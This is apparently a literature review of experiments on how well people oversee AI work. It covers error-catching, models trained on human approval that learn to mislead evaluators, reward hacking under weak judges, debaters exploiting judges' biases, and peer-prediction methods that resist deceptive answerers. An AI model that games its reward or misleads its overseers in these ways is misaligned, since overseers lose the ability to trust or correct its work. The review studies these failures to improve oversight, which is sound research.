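After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants which of their programs really worked. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were more likely to recognise the defect, but no more likely to go beyond the required checks, and their confidence hardly changed. The higher fix rate is encouraging evidence for feedback, but everyone received it, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

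An obvious failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs a larger test. If the result holds, the low-prevalence effect could lead programmers to miss a larger share of defects in ordinary work. The agent's first attempt was faulty in four of the six study tasks, and a programmer who meets defects less often has fewer reminders to look for them.

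Participants who knew the language better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. The gap between tasks was even larger. Participants fixed 75% of the refund defects but only 8% of the defects in another task, so any single catch rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant.

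The study did not measure how often participants wrongly changed correct code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured both kinds of mistake. An assertion is a line of code that checks a condition a program's result must meet and raises an error if it does not. Some researchers hope people could check a few AI-written assertions instead of a whole program.

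Each of 86 Python programmers saw ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion fitted the function. The researchers had checked all the assertions themselves. Programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

One function listed the numbers that two lists had in common, each once. The incorrect assertion for it looked reasonable but rejected the right result if the first list contained a shared number twice. Ten programmers who thought aloud while doing such tasks often checked an assertion against the function's description one part at a time. That method can miss a fault that appears only when someone works through an awkward example.

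Explanations in plain English did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers did worse with a poor explanation than with a good one, but even a poor explanation made them more confident than having none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A poor explanation can therefore be worse than none, because it reassures the reader.

### Training a model on what people approve

If people tend to run the same few simple checks, training an AI on their approval could produce work that passes those checks but is still wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this with small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They first watched ten students judge AI-written programs. The students could run the code and wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers trained a model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

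Training barely changed how often the programs were right, but the share of wrong programs that students accepted rose by 18 percentage points. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. The programs had also become harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

A second task used questions about long stories from an existing test. The test had a reliable answer for each question, from several people who had read the story without a time limit. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had the full story but only three minutes to judge each of the model's answers. Wen and colleagues trained the model on two stand-ins for human approval. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one and from 47% to 70% with the other.

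Later work has weakened the case that ordinary training caused these increases. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the right answer. The second model, which scored the answers during training, never saw the story. The trained model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, but it could still learn to write convincing answers.

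Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, using a newer model and giving both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy did not fall while its reward rose, which had happened in the original set-up. The original result therefore depended on the choice of model or other details as well as on the missing text. They also found similar but milder cuts in the programming task, which left about a third of the problem descriptions incomplete.

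Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human judges. Wen and colleagues told them that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators also have limited information. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper never mentions this. They accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and question only whether this experiment shows how much that happens in practice.

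The original acceptance rates are still good evidence of how those people judged those answers, but not of what normal training does when a model has the information it needs. The flawed set-up does resemble one situation that worries researchers, in which the model cannot find the right answer and the people or systems scoring it cannot check its answers, so training can reward little except persuasiveness.

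### Noticing an error and leaving it

A person who notices an error may still do nothing about it. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) studied both noticing errors and acting on them in an experiment with 12 people who had teaching experience. These experts scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw scores and reasons from an AI judge based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, said how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

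Without telling the experts, the researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The final analysis used 26 of these planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of them, and with 10% of the AI scores that were about right. They were better at catching large errors, noticing 29% of the scores that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four.

Yet the experts changed their own scores in only 21% of cases after seeing a planted error, compared with 17% after seeing an accurate AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their ratings. But these experts had given their own scores before they saw the AI's, and someone who spots a false AI score has good reason not to change their own. Whether their disagreement would have helped depends on how an organisation uses the scores. If it uses the AI's score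 unless somebody objects, the error is caught only if an expert objects.

The four programmers who recognised a defect but did not fix it failed more clearly at this last step. They account for only four of the 30 recognised defects, so people in that experiment usually acted on the defects they recognised.

The planted scores were probably easier to catch than many real errors, because Dong and colleagues removed any that required knowledge from outside the video. One biology video contained a real error that did require such knowledge. The narrator said that a cell copies its DNA during the first stage of meiosis, a type of cell division, when it does so before the division begins. The AI judge caught the error, but none of the 12 experts objected when they scored the video alone, and one remarked that they did not know enough to judge.

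The AI's comments also seemed to help with scores that the researchers had not altered. The experts' average error on these fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the comments. No group rescored the videos without the AI, so a second look may account for some of this improvement. The "right" scores are also less certain than in the other experiments, because one researcher settled them after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. The experts' ability to tell planted errors from accurate scores was almost the same when Dong and colleagues used the experts' own average scores as the standard instead.

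### How much depends on old models

Three of the experiments give both error rates, which makes it possible to estimate sensitivity.

| Experiment | Source of the errors | Errors missed | Sound work rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5 | 62% | about 18% | 0.6 |
| Kaufman and Murali | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 51% | 26% | 0.6 |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Planted by researchers | 61% | not measured | – |
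| Dong and colleagues | Planted by researchers | 56% | 10% | 1.1 |

These sensitivities fall between those for spotting a stranger's lies and those for matching a stranger to a single photograph, though the researchers chose how hard each task would be.

The first two rows depend on models from 2023, as do both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments and the original work by Wen and colleagues. The models' accuracy is the most dated part, since a current model would probably get far more than 75% of such questions right. That would leave fewer errors to catch but also give people more reason to accept whatever the model wrote.

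The ways people caught errors may also be dated. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself. The researchers warn that this would not work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people. The most effective questioner held long conversations that led the model to reconsider its first answer, and many newer models already reason at length before they answer.

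Kaufman and Murali's participants, by contrast, were given a fixed piece of code. A faulty assertion is equally hard to see whichever model wrote it, so their result is still good evidence of how well programmers spot such errors. It is weaker evidence about current AI work, because newer models may make these mistakes less often and make others that are harder to find. The same applies to planted errors, which do not go out of date but may not resemble a current model's mistakes.

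### Where oversight worked

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment with a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out whole social-science studies, from choosing a question to drafting the paper. The agents used four real datasets, including population registers from Qing-dynasty China.

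In one version, the agents worked from start to finish without human approval. In the other, a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and the final paper. The second version also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while in the first the model wrote its own. Three experts assessed the work without knowing which version had produced it.

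Of 100 studies without human approval, 72 had at least one critical failure, compared with 16 of 100 with it. Fabrications, such as references to papers that do not exist, were the main failure in 21 studies without human approval and in three with it. The difference was largest for the Qing-dynasty registers, where the failure rate fell from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that human oversight helps a model most with data that was rare in its training, though they had only 25 studies with approval and 25 without for each dataset.

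The way the researchers counted failures favours the version with human approval. They counted it as a success when a person refused to approve a paper because of a flaw. This makes sense if the aim is to keep bad papers out, but a person who refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. In the version with human approval, 35 of the 100 studies fell short on showing cause and effect, but only 16 counted as failures, so at least 19 weak studies were not counted, presumably in many cases because a person had refused to approve them. On cause and effect alone, the share that fell short still dropped from 69% to 35%, a large improvement.

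People were also only part of the reason. In another 80 studies, Zhu and colleagues tested human approval and fixed code separately. The table shows the share of studies that failed, with 20 studies in each cell.

| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Human approval alone reduced failures from 70% to 45%, and fixed code alone reduced them to 35%. With so few studies, the difference between the two could be due to chance, but both seem to help. Fixed code prevents some errors, so no one has to catch them.

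Zhu and colleagues did not record how the people giving approval reached their decisions or how many flaws they missed, so the share they caught is unknown. One case does show how a person stopped a bad study. The agents planned to test whether a health insurance scheme in rural China had affected inflammation in the body by comparing insured rural people with people in cities. The comparison would be fair only if the two groups had been changing in the same way before the scheme began. The fixed code tested this automatically and found that they had not.

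The AI agents' early drafts played the problem down. Later reviews gave it more weight, but no revision could fix it, and the researcher in charge refused to approve the paper. The code ran the right test every time, so the researcher did not have to think of it. The researcher also had the training to understand the result and the authority to act on it.

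## What can replace a reference when people oversee AI?

The fixed code that exposed the flaw in the insurance study gave the researcher a definite test of the work. Most tasks have no such test, so researchers have looked for other substitutes for a reference. Machine-checked proofs, later events and practice problems with known answers provide ground truth, but only for some of what people ask AI to do. Debate, AI critics, routing and peer prediction need little or no ground truth, but they rely more on judgement.

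### Machine-checked proof

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and released it on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It is that every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes an unusual release that included a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

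The clearest substitute for a reference that we have is a program called a kernel, which checks that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person who cannot follow the argument can still find out whether it is valid, and a model cannot get an invalid step past the kernel by making it sound convincing. The kernel can even check a proof so long that someone reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it.

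The Lean community certified the proof the next day, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof*. The checkers worked through four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the release. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes what they did about each:

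- **Is the theorem stated correctly?** Alpöge had proved the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which specialists had already examined.
- **Does all the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that it did, and the proof files they exported were identical. Each needed about 100 gigabytes of memory.
- **Has anyone slipped in a changed definition or an extra axiom?** The community wrote out the hypothesis again in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved that exact statement.
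- **Could the kernel be faulty?** Lean's official kernel once had a bug that its developers fixed within four hours of finding it. The checkers therefore ran the whole proof through several kernels that different people had written. One took 28 minutes and another just over three.

Computers did most of the work on the last three questions, but they cannot settle the first. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows why by removing clauses from the twenty or so lines that state the results. The release also has separate statements for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. In two of these statements, changing "greater than" to "at least" would make the statement false, because it would then include genuine zeros that are not on the line.

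The opposite mistake, accidentally leaving out too many zeros, is more dangerous because it would make the statement easier to prove, and the kernel would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. There is good reason to trust the wording of the Riemann hypothesis itself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the formal statement 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

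People therefore had to check about twenty lines and the definitions behind them, instead of 17 million lines. They still needed to know the mathematics to do this. The script that tested a drug only on younger patients had the same weakness, because it correctly answered the wrong question.

Formal proof also works only for tasks that somebody can specify exactly. A programmer can state that a function must return a list in alphabetical order, but nobody knows how to state in Lean that a summary is fair or that a model is not scheming.

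### Waiting for the outcome

We can check some AI work against what happens later. If a model forecasts that a company will miss its next debt payment, we can wait and see whether it does, without understanding how the model reached its forecast. People also discover most lies in everyday life through evidence that turns up afterwards.

The Brier score is a common way to score forecasts. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

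We can learn little about a forecaster from one outcome, because a good forecaster who says 80% should be wrong one time in five. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 200 yes-or-no questions to distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone tossing a coin. An overseer who wants to judge a forecaster quickly therefore needs many questions whose answers will be known soon, but good short-term forecasts do not guarantee good long-term ones.

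Waiting for the result is too slow when people must act before it is known, as with advice about a pension, or when a developer has already replaced the model by the time its forecasts can be checked. It is too dangerous when the result is the harm that the check was supposed to prevent. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about dangerous systems, where developers might have no chance to correct an overoptimistic assessment.

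Outcomes can also give a one-sided record. If a reviewer rejects an experiment proposed by an AI system, nobody learns whether it would have worked. The reviewer finds out about bad proposals they approved but not about good ones they rejected, which is roughly the reverse of the passport officers' problem.

### Practising on problems with answers

Developers can also train a model on tasks that have an answer key, then use it on tasks that don't, hoping that what it learned carries over. For example, the model attempts a mathematics problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and the model gets a reward if they agree. Developers can train a critic or a judge similarly, by rewarding it for telling right solutions from wrong ones.

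This supplies ground truth only for the practice problems. It assumes that whatever earned the reward on those problems is also what the new work requires.

That assumption can fail even when the answers are right. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that use shortcuts to solve science problems. For example, a question might be meant to test mathematical analysis, but a model could find the number by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval to close in on the answer. Every step is correct, so grading against an answer key would still reward the model, even though it has done none of the analysis.

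The paper used three AI judges to look for such shortcuts. Two each flagged about 26% of the same 300 solutions and the third flagged 46%, so the true rate is uncertain. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve. An overseer who relies on the answer because the problem is too difficult would therefore have trouble noticing that the method was wrong.

Researchers can test how far a skill carries over by hiding a subject's known answers during training and using them only to score the results. But this cannot show what happens in subjects where nobody has the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that models lag in work that is hard to check automatically, such as creative writing and designing experiments. This suggests that skill at checkable problems does not carry over completely, although the work that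 is hard to check may simply be harder to do.

The students who learned two women's faces by sorting photographs were not reliably better with other faces. A language model may generalise differently, but the students' result is a reason to test for transfer before relying on it.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to win debates in which two systems defend different answers to the same question and a judge picks the winner. Each system can attack the other's claims, so if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie, honesty should be the best way to win. At the time, the three researchers had tried only a basic experiment with images and called for tests with human judges.

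Debate gives the judge an opponent's knowledge of how an answer can go wrong, which an overseer new to the subject lacks. But unlike a trusted colleague, the opponent is trying to win. The judge may also know that one of the two answers is right, whereas in real work both may be wrong. Knowing this makes the judge's task easier, just as it helped the students sorting photographs to know that the photographs showed two women.

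*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. One group of participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group talked to a single model arguing for one assigned answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

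That 16-point rise may overstate how much debate helps. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged debates in this condition, and their accuracy started well below chance. They finished about nine points above the other group, but with groups this small, that gap could be random variation. But *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19, which makes a real benefit more likely. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while one-sided advice lowered it by 1.3%.

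Combining separate judgements helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no further improvement.

### Debaters who exploit the judge

A judge who can be swayed by style may reward the wrong debater. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using 369 people and four detective stories. Participants who had not read the stories read a debate in which one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, then decided who was guilty.

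In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias. They made the arguments longer, added jargon, used logical fallacies or kept returning to information from the start of the debate. Overall, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the rewritten arguments, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points. The study had too few participants to show which of the four methods worked.

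The researchers kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. But a model trained to win would also keep whatever changes verdicts, whether or not it was defending the truth. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might cancel out. The experiment did not test this because only one side used the tricks at a time.

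### Debates with an AI judge

Training a model can require far more judgments than people have time to give, so a developer might use an older, weaker model as the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested when debate helps such a judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. The judge could see the problem and the solution. For comparison, other judges were given the first model's defense of its own work but no response from a critic.

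Debate helped in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected hardly changed. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

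Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule, but it is a promising hypothesis and gives developers something to measure before they rely on a debate. A single criticism also brought most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

This task was harder for debate than many earlier ones. In several earlier experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not, so they helped partly by quoting it. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage too. Debate has the same disadvantage when an overseer has all the evidence but does not understand it.

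Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model through debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model solved a mathematics problem as "Alice" and criticised the solution as "Bob". A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. For example, if Alice got six of the eight votes, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers had the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

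Without Bob, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With Bob, the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed about the same for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the right answers.

With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps of training. This matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy is highest and so can't stop training at that moment.

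However, this worked only after the researchers limited Bob's criticisms to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably go wrong like this unless developers restrict the players. But the word limit could also stop a critic from explaining a complicated fault.

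### Critics and fact-checkers

An AI assistant can help a person check work without a full debate, for example by pointing out possible faults or looking for evidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's CriticGPT, which criticises computer code, did better than individual people. But people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Such critics also sometimes report problems that do not exist.

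Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how much of an AI assistant's work to show people. Their assistant, a fact-checker, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to different groups of people. They focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker was unsure and was right only about 60% of the time.

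| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably worse than with no help |

Only the quotations helped people when the AI was right without making them worse when it was wrong. A quotation is a kind of comparison sample because a person can check the sentence against it, whereas a verdict gives them nothing to compare. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people might always defer to an assistant that "spoon-feeds" them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

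The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study also searched the web, but only after seeing the model's answer. This may be why they grew more confident even when the answer was wrong. Showing people both sides did not clearly help in either study. Jain and colleagues' participants were no more accurate when they saw two reports from the fact-checker that argued for opposite verdicts.

As the pool of participants gained practice, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences. By then, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference on the difficult sentences, and showing people everything made them reliably less accurate. An organisation would therefore need to keep testing its assistant as its staff improve. It should also measure accuracy separately for the cases where the AI is wrong, because an assistant can raise average accuracy while making people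 worse at catching its mistakes.

### Routing each item to the person or the model

An organisation can let the model decide the items it is confident about and send the rest to people, as with doubtful pairs of faces. This works only if the model's confidence is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The method has three steps:

1. Have the model answer each item many times, and use how often its answers agree, or how sure it says it is, as its confidence.
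2. Compare confidence with accuracy on items that have known answers, and adjust the confidence to match.
3. Choose a cut-off that gives the best results on those items, then send anything below it to people.

Routing does not supply a reference for a new item. It uses ground truth about earlier items to estimate whose judgement to trust.

Jain and colleagues raised the accuracy of an automated fact-checker from 87.7% to 89.3% on 1,918 sentences by sending people only the 280 sentences where it was least confident. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Across all 1,918 sentences, the majority answer from several people was right only 80.6% of the time, so having people judge every sentence would have been less accurate than using the fact-checker alone.

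Giving people the quotations as well raised it to 91.3%, but practice may explain part of the increase, because the people who saw the quotations took part later and could have joined earlier rounds. In an even later round, routing reached 90.3% without assistance.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing between more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini on a much wider range of work, including general knowledge, reading long texts, hard science questions and spotting deception. On the 952 test items, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. The study was far too small to show that this gain was real.

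A larger improvement was possible. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so perfect routing would have scored about 78%. The rules found hardly any of these items because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the tasks that involved deception, its confidence gave no information about whether it was correct.

This is a serious weakness for oversight, because people might be able to help most with detecting deception. They noticed attempts to manipulate someone and signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at noticing technical threats. On one of the three deception tests, people scored slightly higher than the model. A good routing rule could combine these strengths, but it would need to use something other than confidence.

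Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the items the model was least confident about. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement came from items the model had got right, and people did not become reliably better at correcting its mistakes.

Another method split each question into smaller ones and gave people only those the model was unsure about. This helped with reading long texts but not with detecting deception. When the question was whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the model produced smaller questions about gardening, so nobody was asked about the suspicious behaviour.

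These results come from members of the public and one fairly small model. Experts might add much more, especially on the science questions, where the public did poorly. As models improve, though, there may be fewer items that people get right and the model gets wrong.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores people or models by how well their answers help to predict one another's, so it needs no answer key. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies this older idea from economics to language models.

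Qiu and colleagues' slides include a puzzle that asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, though most people say three, because going around the large circle adds a turn. The people who set a 1982 SAT exam got this wrong, so even an official answer key may be wrong.

Suppose Alice answers four and predicts that Bob will say three. Bob answers three and predicts that Alice will also say three. Alice predicted Bob's answer but Bob did not predict hers, so the simplest version of the method rates Alice as better informed. We can apply this rule even if we can't solve the puzzle. A majority vote would choose three if most voters made the usual mistake.

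Alice could cheat by making honest predictions about Bob but answering the puzzle at random. The full method therefore has a third party make the predictions. Qiu and colleagues call this third party the "expert", although it can be a weak model. The expert first estimates how likely Bob's answer is, then reads Alice's answer and estimates again. Alice's score is:

log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

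The method repeats this for every pair of answerers and every expert, then adds up the scores.

Suppose Alice and Bob answer a yes-or-no question, each with an 80% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. The expert knows all this but has no idea of the answer. Before reading anything, the expert gives Bob a 50% chance of saying yes. If Alice says yes, the expert raises that to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Alice then scores ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 if Bob also says yes and ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 if he says no.

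| What Alice does while Bob is honest | Her average score |
|---|---|
| Gives her real answer | +0.07 |
| Answers at random | −0.07 |
| Gives the opposite of her real answer | −0.21 |

Alice does best by being honest, even though nobody learns the right answer. But if she and Bob both give the opposite of what they believe, they agree as often as they would if both were honest. Each again averages +0.07, so nobody can tell from the scores whether both were honest or both lied in this way.

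Qiu and colleagues prove that each answerer does best by being honest if the others are honest and everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. They also prove that a large and varied group can make up for differences in those beliefs. Neither proof covers answerers who collude.

In one experiment, researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert model was about 60 times smaller. In other tests, small models that judged answers directly did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size.

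Weak experts often worked better than strong ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer does more damage to a weak expert's predictions because it depends on what it reads, while a strong expert can work out the answer itself. In one comparison, a small expert's scores had a weak positive correlation with correctness (0.19), but a larger expert's scores had a negative one (−0.16). Developers would therefore need some questions with known answers to choose a suitable expert.

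The method also failed and began to reward deception in some tests where half or more of the answerers were deceptive. Copies of one model may be a particular problem because they can make the same mistakes without colluding.

The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So peer prediction worked best in a subject where we often have other ways to check an answer.

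### The methods compared

| Method | Reference supplied | Main assumption | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Ground truth about whether a proof is valid | The formal statement says what people meant | Work that nobody can specify exactly |
| Delayed outcomes | Ground truth and feedback, but late | Future cases resemble those already settled | Urgent decisions and harm that nobody can undo |
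| Practice on checkable problems | Ground truth for other problems | The skill carries over | Shortcuts that give right answers, and unfamiliar kinds of work |
| Debate | An opponent's knowledge of how answers go wrong | The judge can recognise a good objection | Judges who respond to style or do not check claims |
| Critics and fact-checkers | Evidence to compare with the work | People weigh the evidence themselves | People who copy the verdict or no longer need the help |
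| Routing | None for the new item, only a record of earlier ones | Low confidence marks mistakes that people can correct | Confident mistakes, and items that people also get wrong |
| Peer prediction | Other answers, none of them trusted | Most answerers are honest and do not share mistakes | Collusion and common misconceptions |

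## How should an evaluation that relies on human judges be designed?

Debate, critics and routing all leave some decisions to people, so an evaluation that uses any of these methods has to measure the judges as well as the AI. If reviewers approve 95% of a model's answers, the model may be nearly always right, or the reviewers may rarely notice its mistakes. Evaluators can only tell which by testing the reviewers on answers known to be right or wrong.

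Published evaluations rarely give enough detail to assess their design. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged long AI-written texts. They looked for 20 basic facts about each evaluation, such as the number of judges and the instructions they received. The typical paper gave seven. Only about half described the instructions, and none had calculated in advance how many items it needed. The usual evaluation had three judges and about 170 items. Researchers increasingly use such judgements to check AI judges, so a weak human evaluation can also mislead them about the AI judge that replaces it.

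The six steps below are in the order an organiser would take them.

### Step 1: Define the question

An organiser can find out whether a judge got a question wrong if it has a right answer, such as "Does this program subtract refunds from the customer's total?" If the question is "Is this answer good?", each judge has to decide what "good" means.

For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on labelling data and interviewed ten researchers who had done it. They recommend treating each label as a measurement, which means defining the concept before designing the task. The organiser must also decide what counts as one item. One interviewee's team was looking for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts and chose to label whole exchanges instead of single sentences, because they expected judges to agree more. A remark made three times in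 one exchange therefore counted only once, although repeating it might well affect a jury more.

### Step 2: Test the judges on items with known answers

Selecting people by their test scores worked well for face matching, while job titles and years of service were poor guides to ability. An organiser can select judges by test score for any task where some answers are known. Mohanty, Abdol-Hamid and colleagues (2019) used a very simple version in *Second Opinion*, where 300 paid online workers each had to label a facial feature correctly before helping to identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. A single item can be used to screen out inattentive workers, but it isn't enough to identify who is good at the task.

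The test also has to cover each kind of question the judge will face, because people may be as uneven across kinds of question as AI models are. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), researchers tested four AI models to choose which would label an AI agent's messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the known labels, Google's Gemini Flash scored 1.00 at recognising open questions but only 0.32 at recognising challenges to the user. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.70 and 0.85 on the same two tasks. The researchers had decided in advance to choose a model separately for each label, so they could not adjust the rule to suit a favourite.

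Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that test items must represent the real work. If the test contains only obvious errors, judges who miss subtler ones will also pass.

### Step 3: Hide the model's answer until the judge commits

The organiser should record the judge's answer before showing any advice, and keep that answer, because people gave up many of their own right answers after seeing a face-matching system's wrong verdict. For *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in software that runs AI models, two people reviewed 600 bug reports without seeing the model's decisions, its reasons or each other's labels. Mohanty and colleagues likewise hid the face recognition software's similarity scores.

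This is harder when judges are evaluating the model's answer itself. The organiser can still hide the model's stated confidence, its defence of the answer and other people's ratings. Before reading the answer, judges can also write down what a correct one would have to satisfy, so that they have something to check besides how convincing it sounds.

The evaluation should record judges' objections as well as their final scores. In the experiment with teaching videos, experts often disagreed with a false AI score without changing their own scores.

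### Step 4: Include errors at a stated rate

The organiser plants errors in some of the work, keeps a list of them and removes them before anyone uses the work. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so a test in which half the answers are wrong may overstate the share that reviewers would catch in their normal work.

Testing judges at a realistic error rate can take a lot of reading. If 1% of a model's answers are wrong, judges would have to read 4,000 answers to meet 40 errors, compared with only 400 at a rate of 10%. The organiser can use the higher rate if the results state it and warn that judges may catch fewer errors in real work, where errors are rarer. The organiser can also reasonably tell judges the approximate rate, but not the number of errors in each batch, because a judge who knows there are two may stop looking after finding them.

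### Step 5: Let judges answer "cannot tell"

On the same professional test, forensic examiners answered "inconclusive" far more often than super-recognisers and made fewer confident mistakes. If a form offers only "right" and "wrong", judges who are unsure have to guess. Mohanty and colleagues gave their workers a "don't know" option for each facial feature.

Harvey and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a judge may be unable to answer. The instructions may be unclear, in which case the organiser can rewrite them, or the item may not contain enough information, in which case no instruction or training will help.

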